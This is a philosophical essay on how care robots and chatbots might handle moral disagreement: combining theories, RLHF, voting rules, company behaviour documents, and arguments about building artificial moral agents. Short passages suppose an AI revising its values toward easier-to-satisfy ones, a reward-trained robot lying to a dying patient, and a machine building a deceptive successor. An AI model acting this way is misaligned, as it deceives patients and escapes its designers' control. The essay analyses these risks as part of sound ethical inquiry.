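A patient may still object that the company chose the credences. If she believes that nobody may ever keep the truth from a dying person, a robot with a credence of 0.3 in Kantian ethics gives her view more weight than a purely utilitarian robot does. But the other theories can still outweigh it, and she had no part in setting the credences. Combining theories is therefore a better answer to the epistemic version of the plurality argument than to the political one.

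### Could a combined view advise against its own use?

The consistency requirement also applies to combined views, so a combination must permit designers to build the machine that uses it. Suppose that, compared with building nothing, building the care robot is 10 points better according to utilitarianism, 5 points worse according to virtue ethics and *k* points worse according to Kantian ethics. The expected gain from building it is 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 − 0.3 × *k*, or 4 − 0.3*k*. The combined view favours building the robot if *k* is below about 13.3 and not building it if *k* is higher.

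Combining theories weakens the self-prohibition argument, because a prohibition in one theory is no longer enough to rule out building the robot. It doesn't remove the argument, since the answer still depends on how serious a Kantian wrong is on a scale shared with utilitarianism, and nobody knows how to measure that. Borda voting avoids the need for a shared scale but produces a tie here, with a weight of 0.5 for building the robot (from utilitarianism) and 0.5 against (from the other two theories combined).

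A combined view might also imply that the robot should not combine the theories itself. Dale and Saad note that plausible moral views need not recommend their own use in all circumstances. They also warn that a system that can revise its values might seek arguments for adopting values that are easier to satisfy. A robot that could change its credences might similarly become more confident in whichever theory required the least work. Even with fixed credences, the robot could be hard for patients to predict, because adding an option or adjusting a scale can change its decision. A patient who knew this would have little reason to rely on what it told her.

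All three theories offer some support for a robot that follows simple, published rules. A Kantian will welcome a rule against deceiving patients, a virtue ethicist will see it as part of being honest, and a utilitarian can accept it because it preserves trust. Designers who are unsure which theory is right might therefore weigh the theories themselves, choose the rule on that basis, and not program their credences into the robot.

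## Two ways to avoid the choice: follow people's judgements, or build no moral agents

Designers could avoid choosing a moral theory by building a care robot that follows the judgements of patients, nurses or the public. This may appeal to a patient who dislikes how a company weighed the theories and would rather have been asked. Some critics propose going further and no longer giving machines moral decisions at all.

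### Three ways of consulting people

Developers of chatbots commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They then train a second program, called a reward model, to give each reply a score *r* that predicts these comparisons. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))

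Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its replies score highly.

Suppose the dying patient asks her question, and 70 of 100 raters prefer a soothing lie while 30 prefer the truth. A reward model that fits these answers will score the lie about 0.85 higher than the truth, because 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.85) is about 0.7. A robot trained hard to maximise the score will lie almost every time, rather than seven times in ten. The 30 may think it a grave wrong to lie to the dying, and the 70 may have only a mild preference for comfort, but the comparisons do not record how strong each preference is. The result is close to majority rule, even though nobody has selected a moral theory.

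Designers can also hold an explicit vote. *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) describes a proposal for a system that would learn people's ethical opinions and apply a voting method wherever they conflict. In another project, on kidney exchanges, which match donors with compatible patients, researchers asked people which characteristics should give a patient priority, combined the answers into weights, and used them to improve the matching program.

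Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Computational ethics*, explain that such a program needs more than the aim of helping as many patients as possible, because several sets of matches may help the same number of patients but save different people. They also imagine a program that gives priority to patients in better general health. This would put patients with less money at a disadvantage, because they are more likely to have other illnesses. People who found the criterion reasonable at first might well reject that result.

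In 2025 the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling proposed a third method, in which AI systems follow principles that people with different values reach through fair deliberation. A hospital might bring together patients, relatives, nurses and chaplains to discuss what its robots may say. They might agree that a robot should never state a falsehood and should ask patients on admission how much they want to know. Participants who disliked the outcome could at least examine the reasons for it. But people may still disagree after a long and fair discussion, and as Robinson points out, the hospital would then need another way to decide.

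### Robinson's question

Robinson asks how a machine should decide when the people affected by its decision disagree morally. She compares this with two easier kinds of disagreement. In the first, Alice and Bob want to see a film, but Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. A machine that has to advise them can treat their opinions as evidence. In the second, Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling. There is no truth about which holiday is better, so the machine should look for a fair compromise.

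Emma and Fred disagree about whether they are obliged to give up holidays and donate the money to charity. Both would love to go away, but only if it is morally permissible. Robinson assumes that there is a fact about whether they have this obligation, which makes their case resemble Alice and Bob's. But a compromise might also be appropriate, as it is for Carla and Dan, because Emma and Fred each have to live with the decision. The machine could also ignore the details of their disagreement and apply a moral theory.

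Robinson considers applying a theory the weakest of these options. Using a theory that people do not agree on is risky and hard to justify to them, and even those who agree on a theory will probably disagree about which version to use. Some philosophers appeal instead to what people would agree to under ideal conditions, such as Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which nobody knows their own position in society. Perhaps people behind the veil would choose self-driving cars that minimise total harm. Robinson replies that others may dispute this prediction, or doubt that it should bind people who in fact want cars that protect their passengers.

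She finds it harder to choose between compromise and treating opinions as evidence. If the machine treats opinions as evidence, it becomes uncertain about morality and can use the methods for combining theories. For example, Emma might have a 50 per cent chance of being right. The machine may then tell the couple to donate the money if keeping it when she is right would be much worse than donating it when she is wrong. This approach depends on how well people's opinions match the moral truth. Robinson notes that a popular vote on physics would produce bad physics, and that a popular vote on morality might be no better.

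A machine can use both approaches at different levels. Suppose people disagree about a law that requires seat belts. The machine might be unsure whether the law is right but certain that people should settle it by a vote. If people also disagree about voting, this could lead to the same regress as rules for combining theories. Designers must start somewhere, and Robinson advises them to start with whatever carries the least moral risk, which depends on how likely a moral mistake is and how much would be lost by it. For example, a machine that inferred people's views on health care from their Amazon purchases might be much riskier than one that asked moral philosophers.

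This is sensible advice, but to follow it, designers must decide which mistakes would be serious. A Kantian would consider it a grave mistake for the care robot to lie to the patient, while a utilitarian might worry more about an evening of needless despair.

### Baum and Slavkovik on aggregation

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, examine where such judgements enter a machine's decisions. They divide a moral decision into three stages. In evaluation, the machine identifies the morally relevant features of its options and uses them to compare the options. In assessment, it sorts the options into categories such as permissible and forbidden. In decision, it selects a permissible option and carries it out. Here it may consider efficiency or a user's tastes, provided they do not override moral limits.

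Their example is a program that moderates a social media site. Someone posts the photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, during the Vietnam War. The program must remove the post or leave it up. In one version, the program rates each option as favourable (+), unfavourable (−) or neutral (0) on three features.

| Feature of the photograph | Remove it | Leave it up |
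|---|---|---|
| Shows a naked child | + | − |
| Is in the public domain | 0 | + |
| Is a historical document | − | + |

If the program counts plus signs, removing the photograph scores 1 and leaving it up scores 2. If an option needs at least two plus signs to be permissible, the program may only leave the photograph up. If a single minus sign forbids an option, both are forbidden, and the program needs another rule for such cases. It could choose the lesser evil or ask a person, but the photograph stays online while it waits for an answer.

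Combining the three features is an example of value aggregation, which also covers adding up benefits and harms to different people. If it is uncertain whether children use the site, or whether dignity matters more than historical memory, the program also needs uncertainty aggregation. This weights each possibility by its probability, as designers do when they maximise expected choiceworthiness. Social aggregation combines the judgements of different people. Developers often hope that it will spare them the other two kinds, because they can ask the public about the photograph and follow the public's answer.

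Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only moves the moral choice somewhere it may be harder to see. The company must decide whom to ask. It might poll its users, the general public or people in Vietnam, and it might give special weight to Kim Phúc, who is still alive. It must also word the question, and more people will probably favour removal if asked about "pictures of naked children" than about "a famous photograph of a war crime". Then it must choose a rule for combining the answers.

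They also draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that some matters are for individuals to decide, not the group. If someone wants her own phone to block all nudity, it would be wrong to overrule her because most other users disagree. Likewise, even if 70 per cent of the public would prefer a soothing lie, the patient in the ward may want the truth, and that decision should be hers. A robot that asks her how much she wants to know may do better than one that follows a poll, but its designers are then relying on a principle of autonomy that they did not get from a poll.

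### Can social choice theory help?

Baum and Slavkovik present their argument as a disagreement with Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that social choice theory should guide how developers handle conflicting human feedback. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups can turn individual preferences into collective decisions. A hypothetical vote among 100 patients shows why designers might need the theory and what it cannot do.

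| Number of patients | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Withhold the news | Tell later | Tell now |
| 35 | Tell now | Tell later | Withhold the news |
| 25 | Tell later | Tell now | Withhold the news |

The patients' opinions lead the robot to three different actions, depending on how it counts them. If it counts only first choices, it withholds the news. If it holds a runoff between the two leading options, it tells the patient now, by 60 votes to 40. If it compares the options in pairs, it tells her later, because telling her later beats withholding the news by 60 to 40 and telling her now by 65 to 35.

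Conitzer and colleagues can reply that some of these rules are better than others, and that the theory helps designers tell which. They emphasise independence of clones, meaning that adding a near copy of an option should not change the result. Suppose the hospital adds the option of withholding the news and playing the patient some music. If the 40 patients who favour withholding the news split evenly between the two versions, each version gets 20 first choices and telling her now wins with 35. Counting first choices therefore lacks this property, whereas telling her later still wins when the options are compared in pairs.

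Another property they emphasise is strategy-proofness, which means that nobody can gain by misreporting their views. Counting first choices lacks this property too. The 35 patients who want the robot to tell her now could pretend to favour telling her later. That option would then win with 60 votes, and they would avoid the result they like least.

This reply shows that designers can make the moral choice openly, by stating which properties they want and why, but not that they can avoid it. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always meet a few modest conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too; the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two; and no single person dictates the result. Designers must give up at least one of these conditions, and the theorem gives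 no basis for choosing which.

Moving the choice can still be worthwhile. It partly answers the political version of the plurality argument, because a patient who loses a fair vote has a weaker complaint than one nobody consulted. The epistemic version is harder to answer, since a majority, like a philosopher, can be wrong about lying.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Two of the largest AI companies publish documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic's is *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The philosopher Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and in it Askell and Carlsmith also credit several Claude models with contributing. During training, Claude uses the document to criticise and revise its own answers. Fortune (2026) reports that the 2023 version was a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The new version relies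 more on judgement, because Anthropic wants its models to apply broad principles to unfamiliar situations rather than follow specific rules mechanically.

The constitution does not commit Claude to a single moral theory. *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*, a newsletter essay, quotes the constitution's references to "widespread human ethical disagreement" and to a possible "true, universal ethics". But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that virtue ethics is central to the constitution, and he approves. The constitution's emphasis on judgement fits this reading, though a consequentialist could also want a chatbot with good judgement if it did more good than one with a rulebook.

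Askell defends the approach by appealing to agreement. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), she accepts that ethical disagreement is real but sees "a kind of shared ethics across people and cultures". She says people dislike manipulation and like others to respect them and look out for them without being paternalistic. Almost everyone in the ward might endorse this and still disagree about the soothing lie, which one person would call looking out for the patient and another would call paternalism.

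OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, which the company calls its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz describes an earlier version as a "deontological chain of command" with five levels, plus specific rules for safety and performance. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's rules override those of the businesses that build products on its models, and the businesses' instructions generally override those of users.

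These rules do not commit OpenAI to deontology, because a consequentialist could adopt the same chain of command to make a model easier to predict and correct.

Both companies let anyone read, copy and adapt these documents, and OpenAI invites comments on its document. A patient could look up the standards behind a robot that ran on one of their models. The companies still decide what to include, so neither document came from a public vote or the kind of deliberation that Gabriel and Keeling recommend.

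### The case against building artificial moral agents

In 2019, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined the usual reasons for building artificial moral agents and rejected all of them. They called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. They are replying to machine ethicists, who often say that artificial moral agents are inevitable because robots will increasingly work in hospitals, homes and war zones. The ability to hurt someone doesn't mean a machine needs to reason about ethics, since that would also apply to toasters. A therapy dog works among vulnerable people, but nobody expects it to make ethical decisions about their care. Similarly, a program called Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and leaves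 the decision to a human operator.

They think designers should aim for safety. A lift door that might crush people needs a sensor, and a moral theory would not help. When a machine is too complex to predict, designers can restrict where it works. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but this is harmless because the program does nothing else. Robbins later called this approach "envelopment". A dishwasher, for instance, works inside a box, so it cannot hit anyone with a plate as a humanoid robot might.

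They also doubt that moral machines would prevent misuse. A car that refuses to start for drunk drivers could stop a woman who has been drinking from escaping a violent partner. If machines became better than people at moral reasoning, people might hand their decisions over and lose the skill through lack of practice.

### Replies from machine ethicists

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, agree about the toaster but think that some machines need moral standards. They describe three situations in which safety is not enough. A safe robot will not push anyone into a river, but it will not rescue anyone either. A self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash may have to put one person's safety ahead of another's. And a robot designed only for safety might force a patient to take medicine she has refused.

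They also think that van Wynsberghe and Robbins draw the wrong lesson from the drunk driver. An ordinary car with a breath test would strand her too, whatever her reason for needing to leave. People make decisions every day despite moral disagreement, and Formosa and Ryan conclude that such disagreement affects how designers should build these machines, not whether they should.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies from eight researchers, who often disagree. Adam Poulsen points to a worldwide shortage of carers and recommends machines with limited moral freedom. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls, because independence matters to her, but takes them back if she is about to hit something. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson argue that ethics can even require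 harm, as when a robot pushes a child over to keep him from running in front of a car. The Andersons would keep people in charge where there is no agreement on the ethics.

Fabio Fossa imagines a patient who is gravely ill but of sound mind and decides to stop eating. Her robot keeps feeding her. The robot is perfectly safe, in that it never hurts her physically, but many people would think it wrongs her.

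This example shows that safety and morality are different, but designers could handle it with a fixed rule that the robot must stop when a competent patient refuses food. The robot would then need no moral reasoning of its own, because its designers would already have done it. Alejandro Rosas, another of the eight, thinks such implicit ethical agents are enough for narrow jobs. He thinks machines will need to reason about morality themselves when they can learn any kind of fact and act in any kind of situation, because nobody can write a rule for every case in advance.

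Alan Winfield mostly sides with the critics. He denies that moral machines are inevitable and doubts that they would increase public trust. But he considered the proposed moratorium premature, because in 2019 the only explicit ethical agents were a few laboratory prototypes. He wants to build more of them as scientific experiments, to learn what moral behaviour requires.

### The neo-Aristotelian objection

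Sison and Redín (2021) argue in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* that van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right, but for the deeper reason that a machine cannot be a moral agent.

1. Moral agents perform voluntary actions.
2. Following Aristotle, a voluntary action originates in the agent's own will, and the agent knows what the action involves and what it is for.
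3. A machine has no will or understanding of its own, and its goals come from the people who programmed it.
4. Therefore a machine cannot perform voluntary actions, and it cannot be a moral agent.

They add that people judge a voluntary action by its object (what the agent does), its intention and its circumstances. Giving money to the poor is generous if the giver wants to help, but much less admirable if the giver wants publicity. A machine has no such intention. It can be useful or useless, but praise and blame belong to the people who make or use it. If someone ignores the instructions and sits in the back of a self-driving car on a busy road, and the car crashes, that person is responsible because the crash was a likely result of a voluntary choice.

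The third premise is the most doubtful. Human goals also come partly from outside, through upbringing and biology, so Sison and Redín need to explain why programming is different. They can answer that a person understands the goals she inherited, so she can reflect on them and reject them. They firmly deny that any machine could do the same, but they cannot test this claim.

Even if they are right, designers may still need to build moral standards into machines, because a robot that performs no voluntary actions can still tell a patient something false. The argument shows that the robot would not be to blame, much as the Kantian argument shows that a rule-following machine is not a genuine Kantian agent.

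Sison and Redín have a better argument against the claim that people need such machines. Formosa and Ryan say that a self-driving car must make moral choices because a human would be too slow to step in. Sison and Redín answer that people decided to put the car on the road without a driver, and could decide not to. The existence of landmines does not oblige anyone to use them or to invent better ones. This is true, but it doesn't settle whether keeping the cars off the road would be right. If self-driving cars would save thousands of lives a year, as Formosa and Ryan expect, banning them would also lead to deaths.

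### Machines that only advise

Designers may be able to keep many of the benefits by building machines that advise people but do not act themselves. Tonkens accepts that his argument about virtue ethics may not apply to such machines, and Sison and Redín also allow AI to support human moral decisions. Corti is an example, although its advice is medical. MedEthEx, an early program by the Andersons, advised on dilemmas in medical ethics, using a principle it had extracted from experts' judgements.

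An adviser has an advantage over a robot that acts, because it does not need to settle on a single answer. It could tell the nurse that a utilitarian would probably withhold the news for now, that a Kantian would object if the patient had asked, and that the patient told a colleague yesterday that she hates surprises. The nurse would then decide and could explain her decision to the patient. The adviser's designers would still have to choose which theories and facts it mentions, but a nurse can notice an omission and ask about it.

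Advice still has moral effects. Robinson remarks that a system that only gave advice would be useless if it could not affect anyone. People may also stop checking the advice. Suppose a machine gives a nurse 60 recommendations during a shift, and she needs two minutes to think about each one. If she has only 20 minutes, she can consider ten and must accept or ignore the other 50 without thinking. If she accepts them, the machine has in effect made five-sixths of the decisions, while she remains responsible for all of them.

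Advisers are therefore most useful for decisions that are rare, important and not urgent, such as when to tell a patient that she is dying. They are little help when a car is about to crash. They may also weaken nurses' moral skills, although Formosa and Ryan think people would still have plenty of chances to practise those skills with one another.

### Can systems already in use avoid moral choices?

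A moderation program cannot avoid affecting people in morally significant ways. If it does nothing about the photograph, the photograph stays up. A kidney-matching program that ignores ethics and picks at random between two equally large sets of matches still determines who receives a kidney, and a lottery is one of the methods people defend as fair.

Such programs can avoid moral reasoning, however, if their designers decide what counts as an acceptable photograph or a fair match and write it into the program as a fixed rule. This satisfies van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who object to machines with moral reasoning of their own. But the designers have still chosen the moral standards, so people who disagree with their choice have the same complaint as before.

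This position is harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots, because envelopment does not work for a system that people can ask about anything. The patient's daughter might ask one whether she should tell her mother the truth, how to word a message to her estranged brother, or whether she may stop visiting for a week because she is exhausted. Designers could make the chatbot refuse all moral questions, but they would first have to decide which questions are moral, and the one about the message looks like a request for writing help. A refusal also has consequences, since the daughter may have nobody else to ask at three in the morning.

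The chatbot could describe several views and leave the decision to her, as an adviser would. This is often a good answer, but it is not neutral. If she asked whether she could slip her mother a fatal dose to inherit sooner, a balanced survey of opinions would be a terrible reply. The chatbot, or whoever trained it, must decide which questions reasonable people disagree about and which have an answer that is plainly wrong. No fixed list will cover every question people ask, so a chatbot that answers them well has to apply moral standards to new cases. By the usual definition, that makes it an artificial moral agent. Banning such agents would now mean withdrawing products people already use.

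## Must a theory permit the machine it governs?

Suppose a chatbot that follows Kantian ethics concludes that its makers should never have built it. Under the consistency requirement, if that conclusion is correct, the makers should not have given it Kantian ethics. The self-prohibition argument depends on this requirement. If designers may use a theory that forbids their project, they could still build machines that follow Kantian ethics or virtue ethics, even if Tonkens is right about what those theories forbid.

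### Reasons for the requirement

One reason for the requirement is that otherwise the machine would have to condemn its own making. If a hospital bought a Kantian care robot for its moral judgement, the robot would judge that nobody should have made it. If the makers trust that judgement in caring for patients, they need to explain why they ignored it when they built the robot.

Another reason is that a company cannot sincerely use Kantian ethics to justify how its robot treats people if it ignored Kantian ethics when deciding what to build. If the dying patient asked why the robot will not tell her a comforting lie, the company might answer that lying would treat her merely as a means, but she could reply that the company made the robot merely as a means.

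In a note to his paper on virtue ethics, Tonkens writes that nothing so far suggests that a moral machine could not meet the requirement. He also recommends thinking about the requirement early, because engineers may build advanced moral agents on top of simpler systems.

### A wrongly made agent can act rightly

The woman in the earlier example, whose father tricked her mother into having a child, can condemn what he did and still believe that she ought to tell the truth. The two judgements are about different acts by different people. A Kantian robot could likewise condemn its makers and still treat patients well.

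Parfit gives a more general reason to judge the making and the acting separately. In the case of the man who lets his enemy film him to save his children, Parfit adds that the enemy will also kill the children if the man gets rid of his disposition to give in to blackmail. The man therefore ought to keep the disposition, but he still acts wrongly each time he commits a crime to save his career. If it can be right to create a disposition but wrong to act on it, the reverse is presumably possible too.

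The comparison with the woman is limited because her father's deception is in the past, while the hospital goes on using the robot. If the robot is a person with no choice about its work, the hospital wrongs it on every shift. Formosa and Ryan think this is a reason not to mistreat such machines, but not a reason against creating them, just as the ban on enslaving babies is not a reason against having babies. They add that it might be better for a robot to exist in a world that enslaves robots than not to exist. This is hard to accept, because the same reasoning could excuse breeding human slaves whose lives were worth living. Their comparison with babies is more convincing, but it defends only makers who intend to treat the robot properly.

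The argument from sincerity applies only to makers who justify the robot's conduct by saying that its theory is true. A company could truthfully say that it chose Kantian rules because patients want a robot that never lies to them. It would be no more hypocritical than a caterer who eats meat but writes a vegan menu for vegan guests.

The main fault in the requirement is that it judges designers by the machine's theory. What designers may do depends on the correct moral theory or, if they don't know which that is, on the views they have reason to accept. If the correct theory forbids building a machine that follows it, designers must not build one, but that prohibition comes from the theory itself and needs no separate requirement. If the machine's theory is incorrect, it has no authority over them.

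### Programming and acting

A theory may also imply different verdicts on programming a machine and on what the machine then does. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, reject the view that designers may program a machine to do something only if an impartial human could permissibly do it in the same situation. Programming a machine gives it a disposition, which it may act on many times or never.

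In one of their examples, a police department programs robots to respond to any kidnapping with immediate lethal force, which would kill the hostages too. If the department publicises this, probably nobody will take hostages, so the programming may be permissible. It would still be wrong for a human operator to order such an attack during a real kidnapping. For the example to work, deterrence must be almost perfect, since a single kidnapper who had not heard about the robots could cause a massacre.

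A second example does not rely on deterrence. Three unconscious patients have blood types A, B and AB. Their disease will soon develop into one of three equally likely forms, the same form in all three patients. Each form spares one blood type and kills people with the other two. A drug reverses this, killing the patient who would have survived and curing the other two. Once doctors know which form the disease has taken, giving the drug means knowingly killing one patient to save two, and most people would balk at that. But engineers programming a medical robot in advance do not know which patient the drug would kill. If the robot gives the drug, each patient's chance of death falls from 2/3 to 1/3, so programming it to do so is in every patient's interest.

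One objection is that the engineers already know that giving the drug will seem wrong whichever form the disease takes, so they should judge it wrong now. Francis and Karhu reply that ordinary morality does not consistently follow this principle. Many people think preventing one death matters more than preventing any number of headaches, yet they accept aspirin deliveries even though the extra traffic is bound to kill somebody.

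If Francis and Karhu are right, a theory can forbid a nurse from giving the drug and still permit engineers to build a robot that gives it. They think it can also be wrong to program a machine to do something a person may do. So a theory is not inconsistent merely because it approves of honest nurses and forbids honest robots.

### Four different claims

People who call a moral theory self-defeating may be making any of four claims. Each needs different support and has different consequences for designers.

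| Claim | Earlier argument for it | What designers could still do if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The theory is false | Grau's objection that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons | Use the theory in a machine if the correct theory permits this |
| The theory forbids building a machine that follows it | Tonkens on Kantian ethics and virtue ethics, and the argument from lost trust for consequentialism | Build a machine that follows other standards |
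| The theory advises others not to believe it | Sidgwick on utilitarianism | Accept the theory themselves and give the machine simpler rules |
| A machine cannot follow the theory | The argument that Kantian agents must be free | Build a machine that only behaves as the theory requires |

If Tonkens's arguments succeed, they show that two theories forbid certain machines, provided the machines are free or autonomous enough for their makers to wrong them. If patients react as the argument from lost trust assumes, consequentialism counts against some maximising machines. None of these arguments shows that any theory is false.

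Cholbi's *What's wrong with esoteric morality* defines an esoteric theory as one that, if true, gives some people sufficient reason not to embrace it. To embrace a theory is to believe it and rely on it when deciding what to do. Designers can separate belief from reliance. They might believe consequentialism but build a robot that never relies on it, or build one that relies on a theory they do not believe.

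Ionescu (2025), in *The Consequentialist Judgment Paradox*, tries to derive a contradiction by applying consequentialism to itself. Ionescu imagines a judge who can answer only "moral" or "immoral", and a mechanism that does something terrible if the answer is "moral" and something good if it is "immoral". The judge is asked whether it is moral for the judge to pass judgement. Answering "moral" has a terrible result, so judging was wrong, while answering "immoral" has a good result, so judging was right. Ionescu concludes that consequentialism is either incoherent or unable to settle some cases.

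A consequentialist can avoid the contradiction by distinguishing whether an answer is true from whether it is right to give. The judge should answer "immoral" because that has the best result, even though it is false. Ionescu makes a similar distinction when defending deontology, noting that it can be wrong to say something true, such as telling a killer where the intended victim is.

Whether a machine can follow a theory depends on whether following it requires appreciating moral reasons or only behaving as the theory directs. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* reports that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) thought robots could only follow pre-programmed rules and could not appreciate reasons. It replies that this view ignores machine learning, citing the Go-playing program AlphaGo. AlphaGo is good evidence that machines are not limited to rules their programmers wrote,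 but winning at Go does not show that a machine appreciates a moral reason. A designer who only wants a robot to behave honestly can leave open whether it appreciates moral reasons.

### The publicity condition

The argument from sincerity resembles Rawls's publicity condition, which says that people choosing principles of justice should assume everyone will know about those principles. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, distinguishes this from two weaker conditions. The weakest rules out a theory that could ever require everyone not to accept it. A stricter one rules out a theory that could ever require even one person not to accept it. Rawls's condition is stricter still, because everyone must also be able to acknowledge the theory openly to one another.

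Rawls's publicity condition gives little support to the consistency requirement. Kantians could tell everyone that nobody may build a free machine for human use, and virtue ethicists could also state their objections publicly. A theory can therefore forbid its own use in machines and still meet the condition. The condition is a more serious problem for a hospital that secretly installs a maximising robot and tells patients that the robot never lies.

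According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), Kant proposed a publicity test for politics, under which actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if their maxims are incompatible with publicity. One difficulty is that openness can defeat a good plan. Police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would find nobody there, but the need for secrecy does not make the raid unjust. Similarly, a hospital might have a good reason not to publish exactly how its robot detects thieves.

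Sidgwick, who wanted to keep some exceptions to moral rules secret, compared lying with celibacy. He thought either would be a disaster if everyone did it. In his view, moralists can safely say that celibacy is permissible because most people will still want to marry, but they cannot safely say this about lying, because people's aversion to it would fade once they all regarded it as legitimate. A robot with a fixed program has no aversion that could fade, so a hospital could announce an exception without making the robot lie more often than announced.

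The announcement could still make patients lose trust in the hospital. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Adrian Piper's argument that even a society of fully enlightened utilitarians might have reason to keep secrets. If people kept promises only when they calculated that it was best to do so, they could not predict what others would do and would have trouble making plans together.

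Consequentialists can respond by rejecting the publicity condition, as De Lazari-Radek and Singer do when they defend esoteric morality. Eggleston argues that the condition begs the question and demands too much. He also cites Samuel Scheffler's reply to philosophers who make publicity part of the definition of morality. Scheffler argues that consequentialists could accept this definition, which would still leave open whether people should follow "moral" principles or consequentialist ones.

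This is a good defence of consequentialism as a theory, but it does not justify a company in keeping its machine's standards secret. Even if a moral theory can be true but unsuitable to publish, a patient may reasonably demand to know what standards govern the robot that treats her. Publicity is more plausible as a duty companies owe to the people their machines affect than as a test of which theory is true.

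### Which builders may build which machines

The table below separates the theory used to judge the builder from the theory the machine follows. For the sake of argument, we accept the conclusion of the self-prohibition arguments that each theory forbids its own use. We also assume that patients know which robot they have, and that the harms and benefits to the hospital are the same as in the earlier example of lost trust. The Kantian machine is a free agent, as Kant's ethics requires, and the consequentialist machine is a calculating program with no experiences.

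| Builder's theory | Consequentialist machine | Kantian machine | Virtuous machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Forbids, because patients trust it less and a rule-keeping robot does more good | Permits, because it never deceives patients and so keeps their trust | Depends on whether patients can predict it well enough to trust it |
| Kantian ethics | Depends on whether it would deceive or sacrifice people | Forbids, because its makers treat a free agent merely as a means | Depends on whether it is free or only has trained habits |
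| Virtue ethics | Depends on whether a virtuous engineer would expose patients to its lies | Depends on whether its makers let it choose its own work | Forbids, because its makers give it a role without its consent |

Consequentialism forbids a consequentialist machine here but permits a Kantian one. Kantian ethics forbids a Kantian machine but might permit a consequentialist one whose job gives it no opportunity to deceive or sacrifice anyone, such as planning the hospital's deliveries.

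It is difficult to say whether a Kantian may build a consequentialist machine. *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a book review in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes an argument by Talbot, Jenkins and Purves that robots should follow consequentialist ethics because they are not really moral agents. They add that this does not make it permissible for humans, who are moral agents, to create such robots. An engineer who knows that a robot will kill one patient to save five may be responsible for the killing even if the robot is not.

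The engineer might reply that such cases will almost never arise. Francis and Karhu discuss a suggestion by Talbot and colleagues that the moral constraint against a possible harm might weaken faster than the probability of the harm falls. A small enough risk of violating someone's rights might then be acceptable for the sake of an equally unlikely but very large benefit. Even if this is right, companies usually sell many machines. If each of 100,000 self-driving cars has a 0.01 per cent chance of facing such a case, the chance that none ever does is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0045 per cent.

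### Do the bans add up?

Suppose all three theories forbid their own use. Under the consistency requirement, designers may not build a machine that follows any of them. Without the requirement, a theory's ban binds designers only if that theory is correct. At most one of the three can be correct, so at most one of the bans is binding. No machine in the table is forbidden by all three theories.

The plurality argument weakens the bans further, because if nobody knows which theory is correct, designers cannot know which ban to obey. Suppose they are certain that Kantian ethics forbids Kantian machines and that no other theory does. Their confidence that building a Kantian machine is wrong should then match their credence in Kantian ethics, whether that is 90 per cent or 30 per cent. Designers must therefore take a theory's ban on its own use more seriously when they have more reason to choose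 that theory.

Uncertainty does not entirely cancel a ban. A 30 per cent chance of enslaving a person may be reason enough not to build a machine, and designers cannot treat another theory's permission as final. A theory's objections may also apply to machines that follow other theories. If a virtuous machine is free, for example, a Kantian will object to making it merely for human use. A broad ban on machines that are persons could therefore be justified, but it would rest on their moral status, not on a conflict between the standards they follow and the act of making them.

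### Machines that design their successors

If an AI system applies its own moral theory when it designs its successor, any ban in that theory on building such a machine applies directly to its choice. The system cannot ignore the ban and still follow the theory. Human designers are not bound in this way, because they can reject the theory they put into a machine.

A consequentialist machine might build a rule-keeping successor if it calculated that this would do more good than building a copy of itself. A Kantian machine that agreed with Tonkens would refuse to make another free agent, though it might make a simple tool. In each case, the successor would not follow its maker's theory. People who choose a theory for one machine may therefore have little control over what the next one follows.

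Rules about an agent's own conduct are especially easy to lose when a machine designs its successor. Parfit calls a moral theory agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims, for example that each not deceive anyone. An agent-neutral theory gives everyone the same aims, for example that there be less deception. A robot that must not itself deceive patients could obey this rule and still design a successor that deceives them. A robot that aims to reduce deception overall has a reason to make its successor honest, but might also build one that tells a few lies to prevent many others.

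Designers could add the rule "build no machine that deceives patients". The successor would be honest, but it could build a dishonest machine unless it had inherited the rule too. Each machine must therefore pass on both the ban on deception and the duty to pass it on. Even so, if each redesign has a 95 per cent chance of preserving the rules, the chance that they survive ten is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰).

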